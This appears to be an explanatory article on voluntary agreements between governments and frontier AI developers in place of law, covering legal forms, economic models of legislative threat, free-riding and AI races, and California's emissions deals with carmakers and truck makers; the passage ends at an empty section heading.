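# Voluntary Agreements Between Governments and Frontier AI Developers in Place of Law

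## What is a voluntary agreement between a government and an AI developer?

A voluntary agreement is a set of commitments that a company negotiates with a government but is not legally required to make. Governments use such agreements where they might otherwise seek legislation, which would bind companies whether or not they agreed. Since 2023 the US government has relied on them heavily in dealing with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The commitments include letting officials test models before release, protecting models from theft and bringing in outside auditors.

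Voluntary agreements between governments and companies are much older than the AI industry. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, cite a European Commission survey that counted more than 300 agreements between public authorities and industry, two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands. In health policy, Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence on agreements between business and government to help evaluate England's Public Health Responsibility Deal.

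Börkey and Lévêque distinguish three arrangements that are often called "voluntary". In a unilateral commitment, firms write their own targets and the rules for meeting them. In a public voluntary scheme, a public body writes the standards and firms choose whether to adopt them. In a negotiated agreement, the public body and the firms decide the content together. Most of the AI deals are negotiated agreements. The federal framework for reviewing frontier models under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 may be closer to a public scheme, but outsiders could not easily tell how much companies had shaped it. On September 9, a group of policy advocates was still asking the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

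### Five forms, from the loosest to the tightest

Commitments differ in how much legal force stands behind them, and five forms make a rough ladder.

The least binding kind of commitment is a company's own policy, such as OpenAI's Charter, a published statement of the principles the company means to follow. The Charter is not an agreement, because no government is a party to it, and OpenAI can rewrite it alone.

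Another kind of voluntary agreement is a public pledge made with a government. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the 2026 accord), which has one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson describing its contents as "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry". Trump called the accord "morally binding".

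A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is more formal than a pledge. It is a signed document recording what two parties intend to do, usually written so that a court will not enforce it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, Axios quoted a spokesperson who said those partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs".

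Either party to an enforceable contract can take the other to court for breaking it. In July 2019, California announced a voluntary deal on vehicle emissions with four carmakers. Autoblog (2020) reported that the state and the companies had turned the deal into binding agreements by August 2020.

The most binding kind of voluntary agreement is a settlement or order backed by existing law, in which an official who already has legal power over a company agrees how to use it. When OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to restructure in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware (each state's chief legal officer) could have objected under the laws that protect charities. Both agreed not to, on conditions. One condition, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), is that a safety committee of the nonprofit's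 board keeps the power to halt a model's release. The deal still counts as voluntary because no statute required that condition, but OpenAI was much less free to refuse than a company asked to sign a pledge.

A document's title doesn't reliably show how binding it is. American courts look at the wording. Broadly, a contract needs an offer, an acceptance, something given in exchange and an intention to be bound. California's half of the OpenAI deal, the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), is titled a memorandum of understanding, which is the name of a weaker form of agreement. Yet both parties accept the San Francisco Superior Court's jurisdiction over disputes, and neither can end the deal without the other's written consent. OpenAI also agreed in the MOU that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter and use its principles, so a policy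 that OpenAI had adopted alone became part of a deal with the state.

### One company at a time

A bilateral deal is between one public body and one company. *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars*, from the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, describes the carmaker contracts as "individual bilateral agreements". The board posts a separate document for each of the five companies that eventually signed. CAISI also makes a separate testing agreement with each developer. The 2026 accord, by contrast, is a single text signed by six companies.

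When firms sign separately, each is responsible for its own conduct. Börkey and Lévêque illustrate this by comparing the Netherlands with Germany. In the Dutch system, a trade association first signs a declaration of intent with no legal value, and then each willing firm signs its own contract, which can make it liable in a civil court. German agreements usually set one target for a whole branch of industry. If the branch misses it, the government responds with a new law that applies to every firm, including those that did their part. This may tempt a company to free-ride, benefiting from its competitors' restraint without accepting the limits itself.

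An industry-wide rule applies to every firm, including those that would never have signed an agreement. US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and take comments before they finalise it, whereas officials can negotiate a bilateral deal in private and vary the terms by company. Frontier AI looks well suited to deals because so few companies work at the frontier that a handful of signatures covers a large share of it. However, deals do not cover new entrants or foreign developers that have not signed, so that share can shrink.

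### Three ways a deal can replace a statute

Some agreements fill a gap until a law passes. For example, the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments in July 2023 (the 2023 commitments), which the companies intended to keep until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

Other agreements exist because the legislature is deadlocked or something else prevents the government from making rules in the usual way. The White House proposed a legislative framework for AI in 2026, and in July the policy database AGORA still listed it as not enacted in its entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In 2020, California made agreements with carmakers while it was in court trying to restore its authority over vehicle emissions.

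A company may also offer an agreement to prevent a law from passing. In 1992 the German environment ministry was preparing an ordinance on scrapped cars, and French carmakers feared that it would become the model for European rules. According to Börkey and Lévêque, the carmakers made an agreement with the French environment ministry to forestall EU regulation and to influence any that followed. Governments may agree to hold back regulation in return for a pledge. After German industry pledged in the mid-1990s to use energy more efficiently, the federal government announced that it would not introduce two ordinances, on waste heat and energy audits.

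It can be hard to tell which of these a new deal is. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the 2026 accord contains a line that it may eventually make sense to codify its measures in law. That would make it a stopgap, but Trump told reporters the same day that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recorded a similar split between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord and called it only "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the work as finished.

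### What each side gains

A voluntary agreement saves a government time because it needs no legislative majority. How much time it saves depends on its form. Trump and the companies signed the accord on the day they met, while California's deal with carmakers took thirteen months to go from announcement to binding contracts.

The government also gains information that it may not know how to demand. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on still-unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. European governments negotiated over waste in the 1990s for a similar reason. The technology was uncertain, and officials needed industry's help to work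 out which targets were realistic.

A deal can also extend a government's influence beyond its borders, as California's deal with the carmakers did. The carmakers promised that every car they sold in the United States, not just in California, would meet the agreed standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*.

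Companies often enter these agreements for flexibility. CalMatters (2020) reported that the carmakers got an extra year and more room in how they met their targets, whereas stricter rules might have applied if California had won in court. The carmakers could also plan investments around known standards through the 2026 model year. Reputation matters too, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the accord's signing when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned."

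These gains come with a risk of regulatory capture, in which the industry's interests displace the public's. Börkey and Lévêque consider the suspicion of capture especially strong for negotiated agreements, since firms help set their own targets. They also doubt that such agreements are cheap to run, because much of the monitoring moves from public bodies to companies and trade associations, and they knew of no evidence that the total cost falls.

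### The American institutions involved

Most of these agreements are American. In the United States, a bill becomes a federal statute if both chambers of Congress, the national legislature, pass it and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto.

The president can act alone through an executive order, which is an instruction to the federal government. An order can put duties on a private company only under a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but he had to ask Congress to put the new term into law. A later president can revoke an order, so orders and the policies built on them can be short-lived. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*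 (2026) credits Trump with eliminating the Biden administration's AI policies immediately upon returning to office.

Federal agencies carry out statutes and orders and can write binding rules only where a statute lets them. CAISI is part of one such agency, the Department of Commerce.

The fifty states can pass their own AI laws and have their own regulators and attorneys general. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at the burden of differing state AI laws, but an order by itself does not repeal a state statute. The 2026 legislative framework would pre-empt state AI laws, but the White House needs Congress to pass it.

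### The main cases, 2019 to 2026

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | California announces a voluntary emissions framework with Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen |
| August 2020 | California completes binding agreements with those four and Volvo |
| July 2023 | California and truck makers announce the Clean Truck Partnership |
| July 2023 | The Biden White House announces the 2023 commitments with seven AI companies |
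| May 2024 | Sixteen AI companies make safety commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and the UK |
| August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute signs testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| October 2025 | California and Delaware set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring |
| May 2026 | CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2026 | Trump signs the executive order behind the voluntary federal review framework |
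| September 2026 | Trump and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the 2026 accord |

### Questions to put to every deal

The form of an agreement indicates how hard it is to break but not how much the company promised, so the same five questions apply to every form.

1. What does it require? The unit of measurement can decide the answer. The French aluminium company Péchiney agreed in 1996 to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per tonne of metal, but it expected to make so much more metal that its total carbon dioxide would rise slightly. (The same deal sharply reduced a far more potent gas.)
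2. Whom does it cover? Germany's energy-efficiency pledge covered about 70 percent of industrial energy use, where a tax or an ordinance would have covered all of it.
3. Who checks? It may be the company itself, an auditor or a public official. Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must give that office timely information about its operations.
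4. What follows a breach? The answer may be bad publicity, a new law for the whole industry, or a remedy, meaning something a court or agency can order, such as damages, a fine or compliance. A Dutch firm whose environmental plan the authorities kept rejecting faced a stricter operating licence.
5. How does it end? A deal may run to a fixed date, as the carmakers' did, or until both sides agree to stop, as OpenAI's does with California. Where the text is silent, a company may be able to leave when it likes, and a new administration may simply lose interest.

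## Why would a company accept limits that no law requires?

A company that can leave an agreement at any time needs a reason to sign it and a reason to keep to it. Economists have mostly pointed to the legislative threat, which is how likely the company thinks it is that refusing or breaking a deal will lead to a law it likes less. They developed the theory in the 1990s to explain pollution agreements, and only part of it applies to AI.

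### The legislative-threat model

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator negotiating with a single firm over how much pollution to cut. If the talks fail, a legislature may or may not pass a law. The firm therefore compares a certain cost with an uncertain one, and it signs if:

cost of the deal ≤ probability of a law × cost of that law

The regulator makes a similar comparison and rejects any deal that achieves less than it could expect from waiting for the legislature. The possible deals range from the least the regulator will accept to the most the firm will concede.

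An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose restraint at level *a* costs an AI company *a*², so each step costs more than the one before. A law would require level 10 and cost the company 120, with 100 for the restraint and 20 for paperwork. The company thinks the law has a 0.4 probability of passing, so refusing a deal has an expected cost of 0.4 × 120 = 48. It will therefore accept any level whose square is at most 48, or up to about 6.9. A government that counts only restraint expects a restraint level of 0.4 × 10 = 4 from waiting, so it will accept anything above 4.

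The deal will fall between 4 and 6.9, depending on the two sides' bargaining power. If the government can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will ask for 6.9, which leaves the company no better off than if it had refused. If the company makes the final offer, it will propose slightly more than 4 and pay about 16 instead of an expected 48. If the two sides have equal power, the standard Nash bargaining formula, which maximises the product of their gains, gives about 5.5.

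| Probability of a law | Expected cost of refusing | Least the government accepts | Most the company accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 48 | 4 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 108 | 9 | 10.4 |

A deal is possible in every row because guaranteed moderate restraint costs the company less than a gamble on severe restraint. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, showed that with one firm a mutually beneficial agreement always exists. But such an agreement can be weak. When the probability of a law is 0.1, both sides gain from a deal at level 2, a fifth of what the law would require. Segerson and Miceli also found that the agreed level generally rises with the probability of a law, and that a high enough probability makes the socially best level possible but does not guarantee it. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*,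 could not rule out agreements that raise companies' compliance costs and leave society worse off.

The example treats the probability of a law as fixed, but companies can influence it. Glachant (2003), *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, models a threatened quota for pollution cuts whose chance of passing depends on lobbying. If lobbying cut the probability in the example from 0.4 to 0.1, the expected cost of refusing would fall from 48 to 12. If the government had all the bargaining power, the company would profit from spending anything less than 36 on that lobbying.

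A company can also weaken the threat of legislation by acting before talks begin. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) studies a firm that improves its conduct unilaterally to pre-empt future policy. This makes a law less likely, so the regulator has less to bargain with. Whether society gains depends on the policy instruments available to the regulator. A frontier developer's own safety policy could also make a law less likely if legislators took it as a sign that the problem was under control.

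Sometimes companies face hardly any threat of legislation. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, described programmes that offer firms modest technical help and good publicity, and argued that they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. A deadlocked Congress puts the White House in a similar position with AI developers. State legislatures can still threaten to pass their own laws, however, so a federal law that pre-empted state AI laws without replacing them would leave the federal government with less leverage in later negotiations.

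### Keeping the deal after signing

Suppose the company signs at level 5 and the threat of a law then disappears. Restraint still reduces its payoff by *a*², but there is no longer a law for it to prevent, so the company's best choice is now level 0, which means doing nothing.

A non-binding agreement therefore depends on the threat of a law that remains after the company signs. A breach will lead to a law only if someone notices it and a legislature responds. If outsiders would notice half of all breaches, and a noticed breach would lead to the same law with probability 0.4, cheating has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.4 × 120 = 24. The company would then sign a promise up to level 6.9 but break any promise above about level 4.9.

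A contract that a court will enforce can close this gap. If the company also had to pay damages of 48 for any detected breach, cheating would cost it another 24 on average, and a promise at 6.9 would be worth keeping. Better monitoring also helps. If every breach were detected, the threat of legislation would be enough on its own, provided it stayed at 0.4. But the threat may weaken, because the company can keep lobbying after it signs and legislators may turn to other matters once they believe a deal has solved the problem.

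### Free-riding when the threat covers a whole industry

When several companies could prevent a law by limiting themselves, each would prefer that the others do it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry of identical firms facing a shared limit on pollution. The regulator imposes no tax if the firms together meet the limit, but otherwise taxes every firm's emissions at a rate high enough to meet it. No contract binds the firms to the agreement, so it lasts only if no signatory would gain by leaving.

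Suppose ten firms each emit 10 units, cutting *r* units costs a firm *r*², and the regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 100 to 50. A tax would have to be 10 per unit to achieve this. Each firm would then cut 5 units at a cost of 25 and pay 50 in tax on the remaining 5, for a total of 75. If all ten firms instead sign a voluntary deal to cut 5 units each, each firm spends 25 and avoids the tax.

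But any one of the ten would do better to leave. The other nine could still meet the limit by cutting about 5.6 units each at a cost of 31, far less than the 75 they would pay under the tax, so they would keep the agreement going. Firms keep leaving until six remain, each cutting 8.3 units at a cost of 69, while the other four free-ride. If another left, the remaining five would have to stop emitting altogether at a cost of 100 each. They would prefer the tax, which the firm that left would also have to pay, so none of the six leaves.

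Dawson and Segerson proved in general that full participation is never stable, although some group of firms can always meet the limit. Their model allows a fractional number of signatories, and when more than one firm signs, signing costs exactly as much as the tax, so the whole gain goes to the free-riders. The industry saves money, but the same reduction costs society more because fewer firms do all the cutting. In the example, the cuts cost 417 in total under the deal and would cost 250 under the tax. Cheaper monitoring could offset some of that loss. Often, an outcome in which nobody signs is also stable, because no firm can meet the limit alone.

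Dawson and Segerson found that if the limit is equally strict per firm, the share of free-riders is the same in a small industry as in a large one. The small number of frontier AI companies is therefore not in itself a reason to expect less free-riding. The result does depend on whom the threat covers. Dawson and Segerson left out programmes in which only the firms that refuse to sign pay the tax. Under such a programme, each company faces something close to the single-firm choice again, because its rivals' signatures no longer protect it from the tax.

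Negotiating one text for several companies may also weaken the terms. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) found a "toughest firm principle", under which the firm most strongly opposed to controls essentially determines the outcome. This would be a reason to expect weaker terms from an accord with six signatories than from the best of six separate deals.

### Reputation, customers, liability and rivals

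Customers may reward restraint. Suppose each level of voluntary restraint earns the AI company in the first example an extra 2 in sales, while restraint imposed on everyone by law earns nothing extra because it doesn't set the company apart. With a 0.4 probability of a law, the highest level of restraint the company will accept rises from 6.9 to 8. Without the threat of a law, the company still chooses level 1 rather than 0, so a reward of this size can permanently support a little restraint but cannot replace the threat.

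Customers also have to be able to tell which companies are careful. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist whose customers cannot fully observe how clean its products are. The firm has reason to cut corners in a single sale, and quality can end up low, but it can gain from building a reputation when it sells repeatedly.

In recent models of AI markets, customers' reward for safety also depends on outside enforcement. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) describes an earlier model in which developers built safe systems only if users based their trust on how effective the regulators were. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer many times and choose how often to check its system's outputs. Stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, and weak enforcement can let unsafe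 developers persist or even dominate.

Liability for accidents, like rewards from customers, can give a company a reason to accept limits. If restraint lowers the damages the company expects to pay, it reduces the net cost of a deal, even after the threat of legislation has gone. But a public promise might also help a plaintiff show that the company fell short of its own standard, which gives the company a reason to make its promises vague.

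A company may even want strict limits if they hurt its competitors more. Dawson and Segerson mention that firms with market power might use environmental measures this way, and cite a case study on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Such a company might accept more than 6.9 in the first example, but only if its rivals have to do the same. It would therefore have reason to support turning the deal into law, especially if smaller competitors would struggle to comply.

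### Models of AI races

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) centres on the fear that a competitor will get ahead, which pollution models leave out. In its model, two developers race through about 100 rounds towards a large prize. Following safety precautions costs money each round, and skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. A developer that wins by skipping them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 such developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

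Without commitments or punishments, developers' behavior depends on the probability of disaster. Below about 33 percent, developers as a group do best by racing unsafely, and above about 78 percent, they choose safety on their own. In between, they would all do better by being safe, but each has an incentive to be unsafe.

Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both sides make it. Developers who break it are punished with a loss of speed, but those who refuse to commit are not punished. In the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy is to commit, keep the promise, punish cheats and race unsafely against anyone who refuses. Refusing therefore brings no advantage, because the rival does not slow down to take precautions. At low risk, most developers stay out of the commitment and take risks freely, whereas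 effective punishment of all unsafe conduct would have suppressed much of that activity. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes the cheats. If punishment is weak or burdens the punisher, however, some developers commit and then cheat.

This is the most direct theoretical support for voluntary AI commitments, but it depends on how the model treats harm. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk, and "collectively preferred" refers to the developers' earnings. If a disaster also hurt the public, unsafe racing could be a bad outcome well below 33 percent. The model also assumes that signatories will race unsafely against a company that stays out, which few governments would want to write into an agreement.

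People in a similar race don't weigh the risks as neatly as the model assumes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps forward instead of one and earned them more immediately, but it raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

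Fernández Domingos and Han also did an analysis they had not planned in advance, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though that pattern was statistically weaker. These were individuals in a game rather than company boards, but the findings suggest that one visible breach could lead to others, and that a signatory falling behind might break its word even if the threat of legislation had not changed.

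*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two companies could slow down without government involvement. In its model, each company chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Each company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's technology is ahead of safety research, and the danger may grow as the gap widens. A disaster ends both companies' profits, whoever caused it, unlike in the model by Han and colleagues.

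The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the profit from going faster. If the danger is low, both companies race, because either would gain by breaking away from a joint slowdown. If it is high, at least one company would slow down even if its rival kept racing, so constant racing cannot last. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, because each company will do what it expects the other to do. An agreement could help in this middle range, even with no law behind it, by changing those expectations. If companies see the danger as low, they need some outside penalty to make them slow down.

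Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh considered companies that can see each other's technology only after a fixed delay, when it is deployed. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, so when the danger is moderate, a slowdown lasts only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Government testing before release might also shorten it if competitors received the results in some form.

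### Where the assumptions fit AI poorly

Most of these models assume that each company knows how much restraint will harm its business. A frontier developer that agrees to pre-release testing may not know whether the tests will take days or months, or what its competitors will release in the meantime. A month's delay might barely affect a leader but seriously harm a company that is already behind. A company facing this uncertainty has reason to prefer loose wording and an easy exit, even if it sincerely intends to comply. The rewards of coming first are also uncertain. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models largely assume an arms race or a winner-take-all market, and that AI development need not work that way. If several companies can earn good profits, coming second is less damaging and restraint is easier to accept.

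The models also assume that others can observe compliance. In the model by Han and colleagues, developers can punish an unsafe choice in the next round. In Dawson and Segerson's, the regulator can infer an industry's total emissions from air or water quality. AI safety has no comparable measure, because much of the relevant work happens inside companies, and restraint covers testing, security and release decisions that do not add up to a single number. A government could therefore get less restraint than it negotiated without knowing it.

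Finally, the set of companies is fixed in all of these models, but new AI developers can reach the frontier while an agreement is in force. In the pollution example, if an eleventh firm emitted 10 units, the six signatories would have to stop emitting altogether to keep the total at 50. That would cost each of them 100, compared with about 79 under the tax, so the agreement would collapse unless another firm joined.

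## Did California's emissions deals with carmakers and truck makers hold?

California's deal with carmakers seems to have held, while its deal with truck makers has collapsed. No breach of the car contracts has become public, and the contracts end with the 2026 model year. Four truck makers renounced their agreement two years after signing it, and since October 2025 a federal court has barred California from enforcing it.

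In both cases the threat behind the deal came from a regulator, the California Air Resources Board, and depended on the state's legal authority. That authority was in doubt when the carmakers signed, but it recovered soon afterwards. The truck makers signed when it looked fairly secure, and Congress took much of it away two years later.

### California's waiver

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. Only California can ask the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive that ban for a particular set of standards. In *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025), the main ruling in the truck dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California sets out the test for a waiver. California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect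 the public at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA must then grant the waiver unless that determination was arbitrary, the state has no compelling need for the standards, or manufacturers could not feasibly meet them.

Since 1977, other states have been able to copy California's standards. Manufacturers therefore face at most two sets of rules, one federal and one Californian. A company that sells a vehicle in California without the board's certification risks a penalty of up to $48,788 per vehicle.

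A waiver is a decision by a federal agency, so a new administration can try to withdraw it. The first Trump administration withdrew the waiver for California's greenhouse-gas standards for cars in the first part of its SAFE Rule, finalised in September 2019, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Major Automakers Finalize "Framework Agreements on Clean Cars" with California*. The second part, in March 2020, relaxed the federal standards. According to DieselNet's *California finalizes fuel efficiency agreements with five automakers* (2020), it would have required new cars to average 40 miles per gallon by 2026, compared with 55 by 2025 under the Obama administration's rule.

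### What the carmakers agreed

Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached their framework with California in July 2019, before either part of the SAFE Rule was final. It called for them to cut greenhouse-gas emissions from their new cars by 3.7 percent in each of the five model years from 2022 to 2026, or about 17 percent in total. But companies could cover up to one percentage point of each year's cut with extra credits for electric and other advanced vehicles. A company that used all of those credits would have had to cut emissions by only about 13 percent. The companies also promised not to contest California's authority to set its own standards.

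The framework's national scope suited both the companies and the state. Just Auto reported that Ford valued being able to meet federal and state requirements with a single national fleet. Rules that varied by state would have raised its costs and limited which models it could sell in some states. Green Car Reports noted that the terms were a compromise, looser than California's original rule and stricter than the new federal one.

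The binding contracts came in August 2020, when Volvo joined. Each settles a dispute that the parties had not yet litigated. BMW's contract, the California Air Resources Board's *Settlement Agreement* (2020), states that both sides signed to reduce "their respective risks" and resolve potential disputes about the authority of California and the states that had copied its standards. Volkswagen's contract (California Air Resources Board, 2020) opens the same way.

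Both sides had something to lose in court. The Maryland Department of the Environment (2020), whose state had adopted California's standards, wrote in a letter to Ford that the litigation exposed the company to "considerable enforcement risk". If Ford had designed its cars for the weak federal standards and California had then won, it could have faced stricter state rules with little time to adapt. If California had lost, the states might have had no greenhouse-gas standards to enforce. The contract gave Ford more flexibility and the states emission cuts that did not depend on winning in court.

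This is close to the legislative-threat model, with a court in place of the legislature. Writing the deal as a settlement also has a legal advantage, because giving up a disputed claim can count as the exchange that a contract requires.

### The carmakers that sided with Washington

The Trump administration objected to the deal at once. Reuters' *Defying Trump, California locks in vehicle emission deals with major automakers* (2020) reported that the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation a month after the framework was announced. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors about what they will sell, and four rivals had announced the same emissions targets on the same day. The department closed the case without taking action in February 2020, six months before the companies signed their contracts. Each company signed separately with the state, which would have made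 the contracts harder to portray as a pact among competitors.

In October 2019, General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler joined the litigation over California's authority on the Trump administration's side. California responded the next month by announcing that it would stop buying vehicles from companies that did not recognise that authority. General Motors left the litigation in November 2020, weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler followed early in 2021. None of them had signed a contract with California, so the new administration probably influenced their decisions to leave more than any deal did.

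Fiat Chrysler had by then become part of Stellantis, which made its own agreement with California in March 2024. Stellantis promised to meet the state's requirements for zero-emission car sales through 2030, even if a court or the federal government stopped California from enforcing them. This promise was stronger than the one in the 2019 framework and resembled the one truck makers had made eight months earlier.

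### What is known about the carmakers' compliance

Outsiders cannot easily check whether each carmaker met its targets. Green Car Reports noted when the companies signed that the exact method each would use to comply was unpublished. The results are also hard to interpret because the EPA tightened the federal greenhouse-gas standards for cars after Biden took office, making them stricter than the contracts from the 2023 model year. A carmaker that cut its emissions in those years may have been obeying the law rather than keeping to its contract. The contracts had their clearest independent effect in the 2021 and 2022 model years, when the relaxed federal standards still applied.

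The best available evidence that the carmakers complied is the lack of a public dispute, but it is weak because the board could settle a shortfall privately. The California Air Resources Board's *Current Litigation* (2025), which the board updates, lists a breach-of-contract suit against truck makers but none against a carmaker. The list does show that the carmakers, unlike the truck makers, have not gone to court to escape their contracts.

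### The Clean Truck Partnership

The truck agreement grew out of a dispute over three sets of rules that California adopted between 2021 and 2023:

- The Advanced Clean Trucks rule required manufacturers to sell a rising share of zero-emission trucks from the 2024 model year, or to buy credits from companies that had sold more than their share.
- The Omnibus rule cut the limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, from 0.20 to 0.05 grams per horsepower-hour (a unit of engine work) for model years 2024 to 2026, and to 0.02 after that.
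- The Advanced Clean Fleets rule required every new medium or heavy truck sold in the state to be zero-emission from the 2036 model year.

Truck makers objected that the standards were too strict and came too soon. Their trade association, the Truck and Engine Manufacturers Association, sued in 2022, arguing that the Omnibus rule did not give them the four years' notice that the Clean Air Act requires. It withdrew the suit when the EPA began considering California's waiver request and invited comments on the notice requirement. The board feared that further lawsuits would make it harder to plan for cleaner air, so it opened negotiations in the fall of 2022.

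The talks with truck and engine makers took nine months. The California Air Resources Board's *CARB and truck and engine manufacturers announce unprecedented partnership*, from July 2023, lists signatories including Daimler, Navistar (now International), Paccar, Cummins, Ford and General Motors. Volvo's truck business, a separate company from the carmaker Volvo, also signed. Several combustion-engine makers did not sign, nor did electric vehicle makers such as Tesla.

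The California Air Resources Board agreed to align its nitrogen-oxide standards for later model years with the EPA's, give manufacturers more notice of new rules and make the transition easier. The board's *Clean Truck Partnership* (2023), a briefing given with the industry, describes the existing arrangement for "legacy" engines. Manufacturers could still sell engines that met the old limit of 0.20 grams if they offset the extra pollution with zero-emission vehicles. The partnership loosened these terms.

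In return, the manufacturers promised to meet California's standards "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation challenging the waivers" or the board's general authority. They also agreed not to challenge the standards or the waivers, and not to file briefs supporting anyone who did. The standards included the 2036 zero-emission requirement, for which California had not yet requested a waiver.

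The manufacturers sounded satisfied. The association's president said they had secured "a single nationwide nitrogen oxide emissions standard", and Paccar's chief technology officer welcomed the regulatory certainty. But the federal court found no enforcement or penalty provisions in the agreement, although Law360's *Daimler Truck North America LLC et al v. CA Air Resources Board* describes it as bringing "stiff penalties for noncompliance". An appendix did specify that sales of legacy engines above a cap would count as non-compliant. The large fines in the dispute come from California's regulations, which apply with or without the agreement.

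The first legal challenge came in December 2024 from an outside business group, the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce, whose members include makers of combustion engines and their customers. It sued all the signatories in Illinois, arguing that the agreement was an attempt to enforce standards that federal law pre-empted.

### Congress revokes the waivers

California had waivers for the Advanced Clean Trucks and Omnibus rules by January 2025. It withdrew its waiver request for the 2036 requirement that month, a week before Trump returned to office. In February, the EPA began sending the existing waivers to Congress for repeal.

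It used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 statute that lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule. A resolution under the act needs only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than the 60 votes that most legislation needs, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026) explains. But the EPA had said in each waiver decision that the act did not apply. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded in 2023 that an earlier decision to restore a California waiver was an order, not a rule. In 2025 it told three senators that the same reasoning applied to the new cases.

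Congress went ahead and cancelled three of California's waivers in 2025, two for the truck rules and one for newer car standards. The House passed the resolutions on April 30 and May 1, the Senate passed them on May 21 and 22, and Trump signed them on June 12. They were harder to reverse than the 2019 withdrawal of the car waiver, which the EPA undid in 2022. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency may not reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless a later law authorises it.

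California and ten other states sued to overturn the resolutions on the day Trump signed them. Governor Gavin Newsom told the board to keep working with manufacturers on the partnership's commitments and to report on their progress every six months. He also ordered it to list the companies that still met California's standards, so that the state could favour them in purchasing and incentive programmes. The state had similarly used its buying power against carmakers in 2019.

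### The truck makers leave

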